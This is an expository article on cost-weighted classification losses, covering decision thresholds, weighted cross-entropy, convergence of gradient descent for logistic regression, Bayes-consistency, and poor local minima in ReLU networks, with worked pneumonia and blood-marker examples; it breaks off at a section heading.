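# Cost-weighted classification losses: when gradient descent reaches the intended optimum and when it does not

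## What a cost-weighted loss asks a classifier to do

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. In medicine, lending and fraud detection there are usually two, a positive class (the patient has the disease) and a negative class (the patient does not). Most modern classifiers predict the probability that a case is positive, and a rule then turns that probability into a decision. The two possible errors are a false positive, where the classifier flags a healthy patient as ill, and a false negative, where it misses an ill patient.

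A classifier's two kinds of error seldom do equal harm. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) use pneumonia detection from chest X-rays as their main example, where a false alarm inconveniences the patient but a missed case can be fatal. They suppose that, under medical ethics, a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a cost ratio of 99 to 1. This ratio is illustrative rather than measured, but it makes the arithmetic easy and is similar in size to the ratios engineers use.

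### From costs to a decision threshold

The standard treatment of such problems is that of Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. It starts from a cost matrix, a table with one entry for each combination of decision and truth. For pneumonia at 99 to 1 the matrix is:

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags pneumonia | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier reports no pneumonia | 99 | 0 |

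Setting the cost of a correct answer to zero is a simplification, since a correctly diagnosed pneumonia still costs a course of antibiotics. It is harmless because the best decision depends only on how much worse the wrong answer is than the right one for the same patient. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the cost of the correct answer from the cost of the error in each class and uses the differences. Elkan requires both differences to be positive. If flagging a healthy patient cost less than clearing one, and missing an ill patient still cost more than finding one, the best policy would be to flag everybody without using a classifier.

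Now take a patient whose true chance of pneumonia, given everything visible in the X-ray, is q. Flagging this patient is a mistake with probability 1 − q and then costs 1, so its expected cost is 1 − q. Clearing the patient is a mistake with probability q and then costs 99, so its expected cost is 99q. The two are equal when q = 1/100, and above that point flagging is cheaper. In general,

decision threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

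When a missed case is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. Flagging a patient with a 3 percent risk of pneumonia is therefore the right decision, even though that patient almost certainly does not have it.

Clinical researchers often use the same relation in reverse, to infer a person's cost ratio from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were at least 20 percent and refuse it otherwise. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, interpret a threshold of 0.1 as a willingness to accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. This is probably a better way to obtain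 a cost ratio than asking a doctor for one directly.

All of this assumes that every miss costs the same and every false alarm costs the same. Elkan's counterexample is credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of that transaction, so a single number per class cannot express the costs. In simulations of customer churn, Lombardo and colleagues found that using the average cost for each class still ranks classifiers well in most settings, but fails when one or two percent of the customers bring in most of the revenue.

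### From costs to a loss

The goal is to reduce the total cost of the errors, but gradient methods cannot do this directly. The total changes only when a case crosses the threshold, and a tiny change to the model usually moves no case across, so the slope of the total cost is zero almost everywhere. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute, most often cross-entropy. For a single case, cross-entropy is −log p(y), where y is the true class and p(y) is the probability the classifier gave it. For an ill patient, the loss is 0.11 if the predicted probability of illness is 0.9, 2.3 if it is 0.1, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The training loss is the average over all cases.

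Class weights enter as multipliers. The class-weighted cross-entropy of a case is

−w(y) log p(y),

where w(y) is the weight of the true class. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on its absence, the ill patient at 0.01 now adds 456. When the weights express the cost ratio, this is a cost-weighted loss.

To see which prediction minimises it, return to the patient with true probability q, and write w for the weight on pneumonia and p for the predicted probability. The expected loss is

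−wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q).

The left side is the predicted odds and the right side is the true odds times w. Without weights (w = 1) the best prediction is the true probability itself. With them, the best prediction is the true probability with its odds multiplied by 99. Solving for p gives p = wq/(wq + 1 − q), and for any number of classes Autor and colleagues prove the corresponding formula

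p(y) = w(y)q(y) / Σ w(k)q(k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, showed that the two-class result also holds for squared error and for the other smooth losses that reward honest probabilities.

For a patient with a true risk of 5 percent, the formula gives 99 × 0.05 / (99 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 4.95/5.90, or about 0.84. It gives the following values for other risks.

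| True probability of pneumonia | Best prediction at 99 to 1 | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | clear |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | flag |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | flag |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | flag |

A cutoff of 0.5 on the weighted output therefore selects exactly the same patients as a cutoff of 0.01 on the true probability. The weighted output is no longer the probability of disease, so a doctor who read 0.84 as an 84 percent risk would greatly overestimate the risk. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 and converting the result back to a probability recovers the true risk of 5 percent.

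Costs can be applied during or after training, and both methods lead to the same decisions. Weighted training puts the costs into the loss and thresholds the output at 0.5. Ex-post weighting trains on the plain loss and applies the costs afterwards, either by moving the threshold to 0.01 or by multiplying the predicted odds by 99. Elkan recommended ex-post weighting for the methods common at the time, decision trees and Bayesian classifiers. Elkan also gave the rule for a variant of weighted training in which the engineer changes the data instead of the loss. To move the threshold from 0.01 to 0.5, the engineer keeps one healthy patient in 99. Engineers call this resampling, and they call the use of weights reweighting. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (Volk and Singer, 2021) applies the same factor to the cross-entropy loss.

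The equivalence holds well in practice for simple models. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted logistic regressions with few parameters to data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of whom had malignant tumours. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the models detected about 30 percent of the malignant tumours. Resampling to equal class sizes raised this to around 70 percent, as did keeping the original data and lowering the threshold to 0.19.

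### Cost, rarity and their product

Many class weights used in practice are not based on costs. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained CheXNet, a pneumonia detector, on about 99,000 chest X-rays. They used weighted cross-entropy and set the weight on each class to the other class's share of the training data. Because pneumonia was rare, its weight was roughly 0.99, against 0.01 for its absence. This 99 to 1 ratio was not derived from the harm of a missed diagnosis. Volk and Singer observe that neural network studies commonly refer to "misclassification costs" when the numbers only reflect class frequencies.

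If the aim is to minimise cost, a class's rarity alone is no reason to give it more weight. Class frequency is already part of q, so the threshold formula doesn't include it separately. Lombardo and colleagues worked out that balancing the classes also minimises cost only when the false negative's share of the two error costs equals the negative class's share of the data. This condition holds if 1 percent of patients have pneumonia and a false negative costs 99 times as much as a false positive. It fails if 20 percent are positive and the cost ratio is 9 to 1. Balancing then gives a weight of 4 and a threshold of 0.2, but the threshold that minimises cost is 0.1, so a patient with a 15 percent risk goes untreated even though treatment would have the lower expected cost.

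Class frequencies should affect the weight only when the training data contain a different mix of classes from the population the classifier will serve. The weight should then be the cost ratio multiplied by a correction for the difference. For example, suppose half the X-rays in a hospital's training archive show pneumonia, but only one percent do in the clinic where the classifier will be used. Correcting for the mix divides the weight on pneumonia by 99, and the cost ratio multiplies it by 99, so plain unweighted training with a cut at 0.5 is correct. It is also easy to make the weight too large by balancing a dataset with one percent pneumonia and then applying the cost ratio as well. This gives pneumonia a weight of 9,801, which amounts to flagging anyone whose risk is above about one in ten thousand.

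Only the product enters the loss, so training with a weight of 99 on a given set of X-rays runs the same way whether the weight came from a doctor's judgment of costs or from a count of the labels. Experiments on class imbalance, which are far more numerous than experiments on stated costs, therefore count as evidence about cost-weighted losses. They need careful interpretation, though, because the heavily weighted class in these experiments is also rare, and 100 ill patients counted 99 times each provide less information than 9,900 different ones. A costly class that is also common would not have this problem.

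### Gradient descent and where it stops

The formula for the best prediction describes a destination. Training has to get there by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, of which a large neural network has millions or more. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction,

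new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient,

and repeats. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from one example or a small random batch. CheXNet's training, with a variant of SGD, used batches of 16 X-rays.

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A global minimum is a stationary point with the lowest loss that the model can attain. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves. It may also be global, but if its loss is well above the lowest attainable, it is a poor local minimum. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The gradient is zero in all of these cases, so it cannot distinguish between them on its own. In SGD, different batches give different gradients even where the gradient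 over the whole training set is zero, so the parameters keep moving unless the step size shrinks. Autor and colleagues describe training a neural network as following SGD over a high-dimensional surface "toward a locally optimal solution", which leaves open how good that solution is.

### Three optima

"The optimum" of a cost-weighted loss can mean at least three things, and arguments about whether training finds it often switch between them. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish the three in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. The first is the classifier with the lowest average loss over the whole population of cases, including future patients. This is the optimum people want and the one the formula above describes, but nobody can compute it because nobody has the whole population. The second is the set of parameter values with the lowest loss on the training sample. The third is the set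 of parameter values at which training stops, because the engineer ran out of time, the loss stopped improving, or the parameters settled at a stationary point.

Bottou and Bousquet split the distance from the first to the third into three parts. Approximation error arises because the model may be unable to represent the best classifier. For example, a straight boundary cannot follow a curved one. Estimation error arises because the training sample differs from the population. Optimisation error arises because training stops somewhere other than the minimum on the sample. Only optimisation error is a failure of gradient descent, and reducing it is not always worth the effort. Under a fixed budget of computing time, Bottou and Bousquet found that stochastic methods gave the best results on new data despite being the worst at minimising the training loss, because they could process more examples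 in the time available.

A cost-weighted loss complicates each part, since a weight of 99 changes which errors a limited model makes, how much a few unusual patients can shift the sample minimum, and how large SGD's steps are. Whether weighted training produces the classifier that the costs describe depends on how far apart the three optima are and which of the gaps the weights widen. In the chest X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues, for instance, networks trained on the 99-to-1 loss scored worse on that same loss than networks trained without weights and corrected afterwards.

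The gap can depend heavily on the learner. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) trained pairs of models to recommend 24 bank products, most of them rarely bought. The models in each pair differed only in their class weights, which ranged from 78 to more than eight million. Such unequal weights should hurt the recommendations even in theory, because they push rare products above likely ones. For a neural network, multiplying the unweighted model's odds by the weights reproduced 98 percent of the damage from weighted training. For boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, it reproduced only 23 percent. The rest of the trees' damage arose because the trained model departed from this formula, and about a sixth of its predictions were exactly 1.0.

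## When gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the optimum

Cost-weighted training produces the lowest-cost decisions only if gradient descent reaches the minimum of the weighted loss and the classifier at that minimum makes those decisions. Neither condition guarantees the other, since gradient descent can minimize a poorly chosen loss or stall before minimizing a well-chosen one. For logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common classifiers, both hold under conditions that are easy to state.

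### Convexity

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of a patient by a coefficient and adds the results to get a score t. It converts this score into a probability of illness, p = 1/(1 + e^−t), so a score of zero means a predicted risk of 50 percent. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^−t) for an ill patient and log(1 + e^t) for a healthy one. Both curves are convex, meaning that they never bend downwards, because their curvature is p(1 − p), which is positive for every possible prediction.

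A class weight multiplies the loss curve for one class by a positive number. The curve still bends upwards, so it stays convex, and a sum of convex curves is convex. The cost-weighted loss of a logistic regression is therefore convex at any cost ratio, whether 99 to 1 or a million to 1.

Convexity rules out poor local minima. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, so if the tangent at some point is flat, no other point can be lower. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum.

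The loss must also have a minimum. According to Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, the minimum is finite and unique if the classes overlap, meaning no setting of the coefficients classifies every training case correctly, and if no feature merely repeats information in the others. Separable data have no optimal solution, as *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) points out, because larger coefficients always lower the loss further. Positive weights don't change whether the data are separable, because they leave every patient's features and diagnosis unchanged.

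### Step size

With a convex loss there is no wrong place to stop, but steps that are too long can still overshoot. Let L be an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in any direction and at any setting of the parameters. Write g for the length of the gradient and η for the step size. One step then changes the loss by at most

−ηg² + (L/2)η²g² = −η(1 − ηL/2)g².

The term −ηg² is the fall in loss that the slope alone would produce, and the other term is the most that curvature can reduce that fall. When η is below 2/L, the sum is negative, so the loss falls at every step and descent converges to the minimum from any starting point. In experiments on two public datasets with overlapping classes, Meng and colleagues ran descent from 1,024 random starting points at each step size, and every run with a step size below 2/L reached the same minimum.

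Class weights enter through L. A single patient's loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, reached when p = 0.5, and the weight multiplies it. For n patients with feature vectors x and weights w,

L = largest eigenvalue of (1/4n) Σ w x xᵀ,

where the largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends most. A weight of 99 can raise L by a factor of up to 99 and shrink the safe step accordingly. Part of this is only a matter of units, since an engineer can divide all the weights by the same number and lengthen the step to match. The unevenness between the classes remains.

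### A worked example

Suppose a blood marker is raised in 100 patients and normal in another 100, and a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Marker normal | Marker raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 5 | 40 |
| Healthy | 95 | 60 |
| True risk | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Ill patients, each counted 9 times | 45 | 360 |
| Prediction at the minimum | 45/140 = 0.32 | 360/420 = 0.86 |

When a missed illness costs 9 times as much as a false alarm, the decision threshold on the true risk is 0.1. The policy with the lowest total cost therefore clears patients with a normal marker and flags the others. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to the weighted predictions gives the same policy. It misses 5 ill patients at a cost of 9 each and raises 60 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 105. Flagging everybody would cost 155, and clearing everybody would cost 405. An unweighted model with a threshold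 of 0.5 would clear everybody, because neither group's true risk exceeds 0.5.

We train the model by gradient descent, with one score for each group. The derivative of the average loss with respect to a group's score is the group's total weight, divided by 200, times the difference between the prediction p and its best value. This is 0.7(p − 0.32) for the normal group and 2.1(p − 0.86) for the raised group. The curvature is at most a quarter of 2.1, so L = 0.525, and gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the optimum with any fixed step size below 3.8.

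Take a step size of 2 and start both scores at zero. The normal group's score moves by −2 × 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.32), or −0.25, which lowers the predicted risk to 0.44. The raised group's score moves by 1.5, which takes its predicted risk to 0.82. Further steps give:

| Step | Marker normal | Marker raised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.941 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.332 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.312 |
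| 5 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 1.302 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.301 |
| Minimum | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.301 |

The decisions are correct after one step, even though the predictions are still inaccurate. This is common when no group lies close to the threshold, so correct decisions are weak evidence that training has converged.

Weighting the loss can make a safe step size unstable. Without weights, each group's curvature is at most 0.125, so gradient descent converges at any step size below 16, including 9. With the 9 to 1 weights and a step size of 9, the prediction for the raised group never settles and ends up alternating between about 0.77 and 0.95.

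The limit of 2/L is cautious. In this example, descent converges at any step size below 2/λ, or about 7.8, where λ is the curvature at the minimum. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models with a single coefficient and features of equal size, and the two groups here are two such models side by side. The result does not extend to all models with several coefficients. For these, the same paper constructs datasets on which descent cycles forever at step sizes below 2/λ, even when all the feature vectors have equal length. Staying under 2/L avoids this on any data.

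Large weights can also make safe descent slow. L reflects the curvature at a prediction of 0.5, but a heavy weight pushes the best predictions towards 1, where p(1 − p) is small. A step short enough for the most curved part of the loss is then too short for the flat part around the minimum. At a step size of 1/L, the slower of the two groups closes about 29 percent of its remaining distance per step when the weights are 9 to 1, and only 6 percent when they are 99 to 1. Unweighted training closes 19 percent. The 9 to 1 weighting is faster because it moves the normal group's best prediction from 0.05 to 0.32, where the loss curves more.

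### What L2 regularisation adds

L2 regularisation adds a penalty of (μ/2) times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss, where μ is a number the engineer chooses. The penalty adds a curvature of μ in every direction, so the loss has exactly one minimum, which is finite even on separable data. The penalty also guarantees that, at a step size of 1/(L + μ), every step shrinks the distance to the minimum by at least a fraction μ/(L + μ).

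But the penalty also moves the minimum. With μ = 0.1 in the example, the best predictions become 0.39 and 0.79 instead of 0.32 and 0.86. The decisions stay the same, but dividing the odds by 9 now gives a risk of 30 percent for the raised group instead of the true 40 percent. The class weights multiply only the data's part of the loss, so doubling all of them halves the relative strength of the penalty. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, call it perplexing that the effect of the weights on a neural network should depend on a seemingly unrelated setting such as the penalty's strength.

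### From the lowest loss to the lowest cost

A surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, is a smooth substitute for the total cost. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent for a target loss if any sequence of classifiers that approaches the lowest possible surrogate loss also approaches the lowest possible target loss. Both lowest values are taken over all classifiers, however complex.

Scott (2010), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, proved the result that weighted training relies on. If a surrogate is consistent for the plain error rate, then multiplying its two halves by the two error costs makes it consistent for the cost-weighted error. For convex losses there is a test that needs only the slopes at a score of zero, where the decision changes. Write α for the decision threshold. The loss on an ill patient must fall as the score rises, the loss on a healthy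 patient must rise, and

α × (slope for ill) + (1 − α) × (slope for healthy) = 0.

Cross-entropy with weights of 9 on positives and 1 on negatives has slopes of −4.5 and 0.5 at a score of zero. With α = 0.1, the weighted sum of these slopes is 0.1(−4.5) + 0.9(0.5) = −0.45 + 0.45 = 0, so the loss meets the condition that the sum be zero.

The test is useful because engineers often modify losses in other ways. Scott considers losses that also stretch the score for one class, so that the healthy patients' curve uses γt in place of t. The stretch multiplies the slope at zero, so it acts as a second weight. If an engineer weights the classes 9 to 1 and also sets γ to 1/3, the slopes match a 27 to 1 cost ratio, and the threshold drops from 0.1 to about 0.036. Adding terms to the loss can cause similar trouble. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026)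 studies losses with an added term for fairness between demographic groups and finds that consistency depends on each part and on how the two interact.

Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Balancing the Scales* that cost-sensitive methods are not Bayes-consistent for the plain error rate, which they count as a serious defect. This does not contradict the results above, which concern cost. The proof uses a single kind of patient whose risk is a little under one half. Clearing such patients gives the fewest errors, but flagging them has a lower expected cost once a miss costs sufficiently more than a false alarm. In the raised-marker group, for example, flagging everyone produces 60 errors where clearing everyone would produce 40, but it saves 300 units of cost. A classifier that minimises cost at unequal weights must sometimes make more errors than necessary, so no loss could be consistent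 for both cost and error rate.

The theorem is a good argument against using class weights when every error matters equally. In image-recognition tests by Cortes and colleagues, where the largest class had 200 times as many examples as the smallest, weighting by inverse frequency lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-100 dataset from 78.8 to 67.5 percent. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images, so the theorem would lead one to expect a fall in accuracy. The fall doesn't show that gradient descent missed the minimum of the weighted loss.

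### When the model is too simple

Bayes-consistency is defined by comparison with all possible classifiers, but engineers train a particular kind of model. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) argue in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* that the property is therefore of little use for understanding a restricted class of models, whose best member may be quite different from the ideal classifier. If a model cannot represent the true probabilities, it must be wrong for some inputs, and the weights influence which ones. Byrd and Lipton give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve, where changing the weights on the points typically changes the line.

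Weighted training and ex-post weighting are equivalent for a model that can represent the true probabilities. When the model cannot, weighted training can reach a lower cost. In the example of the 200 patients, restricting the model to one coefficient forces the scores of the two groups to be equal and opposite. The two predicted risks must then add up to 1, so the model cannot predict the true risks of 0.05 and 0.40. Unweighted training gives predictions of 0.325 and 0.675. Both are above the threshold of 0.1, so ex-post weighting flags everybody, at a cost of 155. Weighted training gives 0.19 and 0.81, and a cut at 0.5 flags only the raised group, at the optimal cost of 105.

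Weighted training offers no general protection, though. Suppose there is a third group of 100 patients with an intermediate marker level and the same 5 percent risk as the normal group, and the score is a straight line in the marker level. The line cannot fit the risk, which is now flat and then rises sharply. At the minimum of the 9 to 1 loss, the predictions for the three groups are 0.22, 0.53 and 0.82 in order of marker level, so the classifier flags the intermediate group. This gives a misclassification cost 50 higher than clearing the group would. Another straight line would flag only the highest group, but its cross-entropy is higher. Gradient descent has therefore reached the global minimum of a convex, consistent loss without finding the lowest-cost decisions the model could make. Ex-post weighting also flags the intermediate group, for which the unweighted prediction is 0.105.

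H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the set of models under consideration, are an attempt to give guarantees for such cases. They have the form

excess target error + target gap ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + surrogate gap).

"Excess" means the amount by which a model's average loss or cost exceeds the lowest average achievable in H, and Γ is a function that is zero at zero. Each gap is the difference between the best average a single model in H can achieve and the average from choosing the best model in H separately for each patient. A straight line can match any one patient's risk, but not all patients' risks at once. In the three-group example, the surrogate gap is about 0.06 per patient, and training cannot remove it, so the bound allows the extra cost. When the model can represent the true probabilities, the gaps are zero and a small excess loss implies a small excess cost.

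The bounds also show how rarity weakens the guarantee. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, study the balanced error, which adds up the error rates of all the classes and so corresponds to weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency. If class-weighted cross-entropy is within ε of its minimum and the gaps are zero, the excess balanced error is at most

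√(2ε / p_min),

where p_min is the frequency of the rarest class. With a class that makes up 1 percent of the data and an ε of 0.001, this comes to 0.45. The balanced error of a two-class problem can be at most 2, so that is a loose but meaningful limit. Because of the square root, halving it requires getting four times closer to the minimum. For logit adjustment, an alternative to class weights that shifts the scores according to class frequency during training, the corresponding bound is √(2ε)/p_min. In the same case that is 4.5, which rules out nothing.

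The bound for logit adjustment also requires that the model can produce arbitrarily large scores, an assumption that class-weighted cross-entropy does not need. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the linear model with limited coefficients that minimizes the weighted loss also minimizes the balanced error, while logit adjustment gives a line at a different angle.

Plain class weights therefore have the better theoretical guarantee, but they did worse in the accompanying experiments with neural networks. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, the balanced error was 62.2 with class weights, 61.5 with no weights and 56.2 with logit adjustment. Such a bound is informative only once training has brought the loss close to its minimum over the whole population of cases, and the bound does not ensure that training will do this.

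### The conditions together

The analysis so far leaves out estimation error, which can put the fitted risk on the wrong side of the threshold even when training reaches the exact minimum. If the true risk in the normal group is 5 percent, a sample of 100 such patients has about a 1 percent chance of containing more than 10 who are ill, and the fitted model then wrongly flags the group. With a sample of 20, the chance of the same mistake is nearly 8 percent.

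Weighted training by gradient descent therefore comes with a guarantee of near-minimal cost if all of the following hold:

1. The loss is convex in the parameters. Logistic regression with positive weights satisfies this, and neural networks with hidden layers generally do not.
2. The step size is below 2/L, with L calculated after applying the weights. With SGD, the step size must also shrink over time.
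3. The classes overlap, or the loss includes an L2 penalty weak enough not to change the decisions.
4. The model can represent the true probabilities, at least closely enough that no sizeable group ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.
5. The training data contain enough cases of each class, in each region where the decision is close, to estimate the risk there.

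## Poor local minima in neural networks

Most image classifiers, CheXNet among them, are neural networks rather than logistic regressions. Between the X-ray and the predicted probability lie layers of units, each of which adds up its inputs with certain coefficients and then bends the result. The most common bend is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a sum z, so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. With one such hidden layer, the score is

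t = c + Σ v max(0, w·x + b),

where the sum runs over the hidden units. Each unit has its own input coefficients w, bias b and output coefficient v, while c is a single constant for the whole network. The score becomes a probability in the same way as in logistic regression.

### Why hidden layers destroy convexity

Cross-entropy is still convex in the score t. In logistic regression the score is a sum of coefficients times fixed features, so the loss is also convex in the coefficients. In a network the parameters multiply each other, so convexity in t no longer guarantees convexity in the parameters.

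The smallest case is one ill patient whose score is t = vw, with no ReLU. The score is 4 and the loss is 0.018 at both v = w = 2 and v = w = −2. Halfway between these points, at v = w = 0, the score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so this loss is not convex. The midpoint is a saddle point because the loss falls when v and w move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions.

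The loss is also non-convex in larger networks. Swapping two hidden units along with all their coefficients doesn't change the output, so every good setting has others that are equally good, and averaging two of them usually gives a worse network. Class weights don't cause or remove this property.

Without convexity, gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, but a nonconvex loss does not necessarily have poor local minima. In the example with t = vw, the only stationary point is a saddle, and gradient descent started from almost any point near it keeps reducing the loss.

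### Units that are inactive on every example

The flat half of the ReLU produces poor local minima more directly. Take again the 200 patients from the logistic regression example, half with a normal marker and half with a raised one, where a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Let x be 0 for a normal marker and 1 for a raised one, and use a network with a single hidden unit:

t = c + v max(0, wx + b).

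This network can give both groups their best predictions, 0.32 and 0.86, so the lowest attainable loss is 1.301, as it was for logistic regression.

Now suppose that training reaches w = 0.5 and b = −1. The unit's sum is −1 for the normal group and −0.5 for the raised group, so its output is zero for everybody. Write y = 1 for an ill patient and y = 0 for a healthy one, and let s be the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 where the unit is active and 0 where it is not. One patient contributes the following to the gradient:

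- for w: class weight × (p − y) × v × s × x
- for b: class weight × (p − y) × v × s
- for v: class weight × (p − y) × max(0, wx + b)

All three gradients are zero for every patient. A class weight of 9 or 99 doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. Only c has a nonzero gradient, and descent moves it to the best constant prediction, 405/560, or about 0.72, where the loss is 1.652. Small changes to w and b leave the unit inactive, so no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, and the point is a poor local minimum. The resulting classifier flags every patient, at a cost of 155 instead of the optimal 105.

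*Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) contains a general proof for regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. If every unit in the first layer is inactive on every training example, the output is constant and local optimisation cannot change that layer. According to *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020), the output of a deep network is constant if all the units in any one layer are dead.

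The death of an entire layer is an extreme case. Single units often output zero, but other parameters keep changing and can bring a unit's sum back above zero. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes units as often inactive at individual steps but rarely dead throughout training. In simulations of two families of image-recognition networks, *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) attributes the problem to slow convergence rather than to units that never respond. Convergence is slow because many units respond to few examples. Engineers can also replace the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which outputs αz for a negative sum z, where α is a small positive number, so the slope s is never zero.

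### Which networks have poor minima

The strongest results for classification use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yt), with y = 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Unlike cross-entropy, it is exactly zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. In *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) analyse a network with one hidden layer and train only its input coefficients. They prove that for every finite dataset that a linear classifier can classify perfectly, the ReLU network has a local minimum with an average loss above 0.5. At this minimum, all the hidden units are inactive on the same half or more of the examples, so those examples have a loss of 1 and no gradient. The remaining examples have a margin above 1, so they have no gradient either.

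With leaky ReLUs, the same loss is still non-convex, but Brutzkus and colleagues show that every stationary point is a global minimum. Because the data are separable, some direction w* separates the classes. Moving each unit with a positive output coefficient along w*, and each unit with a negative one against it, lowers the loss if any example has a margin below 1, since no unit has a zero slope on any example. The gradient therefore cannot be zero until every example has a margin of at least 1. Class weights would multiply terms that all have the same sign, so the argument holds at any cost ratio.

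*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) similarly concludes that, for two-class problems with the hinge loss, inactive units are essentially the only source of poor minima in the ReLU networks it studies. This does not hold for a hinge loss with four classes.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, looked for conditions under which every local minimum classifies all the training data correctly. For separable data, three conditions are enough:

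1. The loss is a smooth version of the hinge loss, which becomes exactly flat beyond some margin.
2. The network has a single hidden layer, or is a deep network with a single-layer network added in parallel.
3. The units in that single layer have a positive slope everywhere. A smoothed ReLU called softplus qualifies, and the ReLU itself does not.

One such unit is enough. A second theorem in the paper covers classes that no straight boundary separates but that lie in different subspaces, meaning roughly that different combinations of features vary in each class. This theorem also requires units that curve upwards everywhere, and it generally needs more of them as the dataset grows.

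Liang and colleagues show with counterexamples that the result can fail when its conditions are relaxed. For example, on any dataset, an ordinary ReLU network without the parallel layer has a poor local minimum. The training error there is at least the share of the smaller class, which is the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the larger class.

For cross-entropy, which they call logistic loss, they show instead that a stationary point of any ordinary feedforward network must leave at least one training example misclassified. As with logistic regression on separable data, if every example were on the correct side, scaling up the output coefficients and the constant c would lower the loss further, so the gradient could not be zero. This argument also holds with class weights. A network that fits its training data perfectly under a cost-weighted cross-entropy therefore never reaches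 a minimum, and its loss can only keep falling towards zero.

Poor local minima can also occur when every hidden unit is active on every example, as Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) show in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*. A ReLU is linear wherever it is active, so the network behaves like a linear model, and small changes to the parameters keep it linear. The best linear fit is then a local minimum. The theorem applies to any one-hidden-layer network with at least two units and a single output, provided that the inputs are all different and no linear model fits the data exactly. It covers leaky ReLUs, even ones whose two slopes differ only slightly. The theorem is compatible with the result for separable data, where the best linear model already classifies everything correctly.

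Yun and colleagues prove their result for squared loss in regression, so on its own it applies to weighted classifiers only by analogy. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training*, extend it to networks of any depth and to a broad class of losses. They find one family of poor minima that do exactly as well as the best linear model and another that do exactly as well as the best constant output. The second family requires an activation function with a flat segment, such as the ReLU.

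The second family has dimension at least m − 1 in a network with m parameters, so nearly all the parameters can vary while the loss stays the same. In the example of the 200 patients, w, b and v can vary freely as long as the unit stays inactive, and only c has to take a particular value.

The theorem requires that the loss have a non-zero derivative wherever the output differs from the target, and that a best constant output exist. Christof and Kowalczyk check these conditions for losses that raise the error to a power, such as squared loss. Weighted cross-entropy appears to meet them too, because its derivative for a single labelled patient is never zero at a finite score, and a best constant output exists whenever the data contain both classes. For the first family, a best linear model must exist, which for cross-entropy means that the classes must overlap.

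### How often training ends in one

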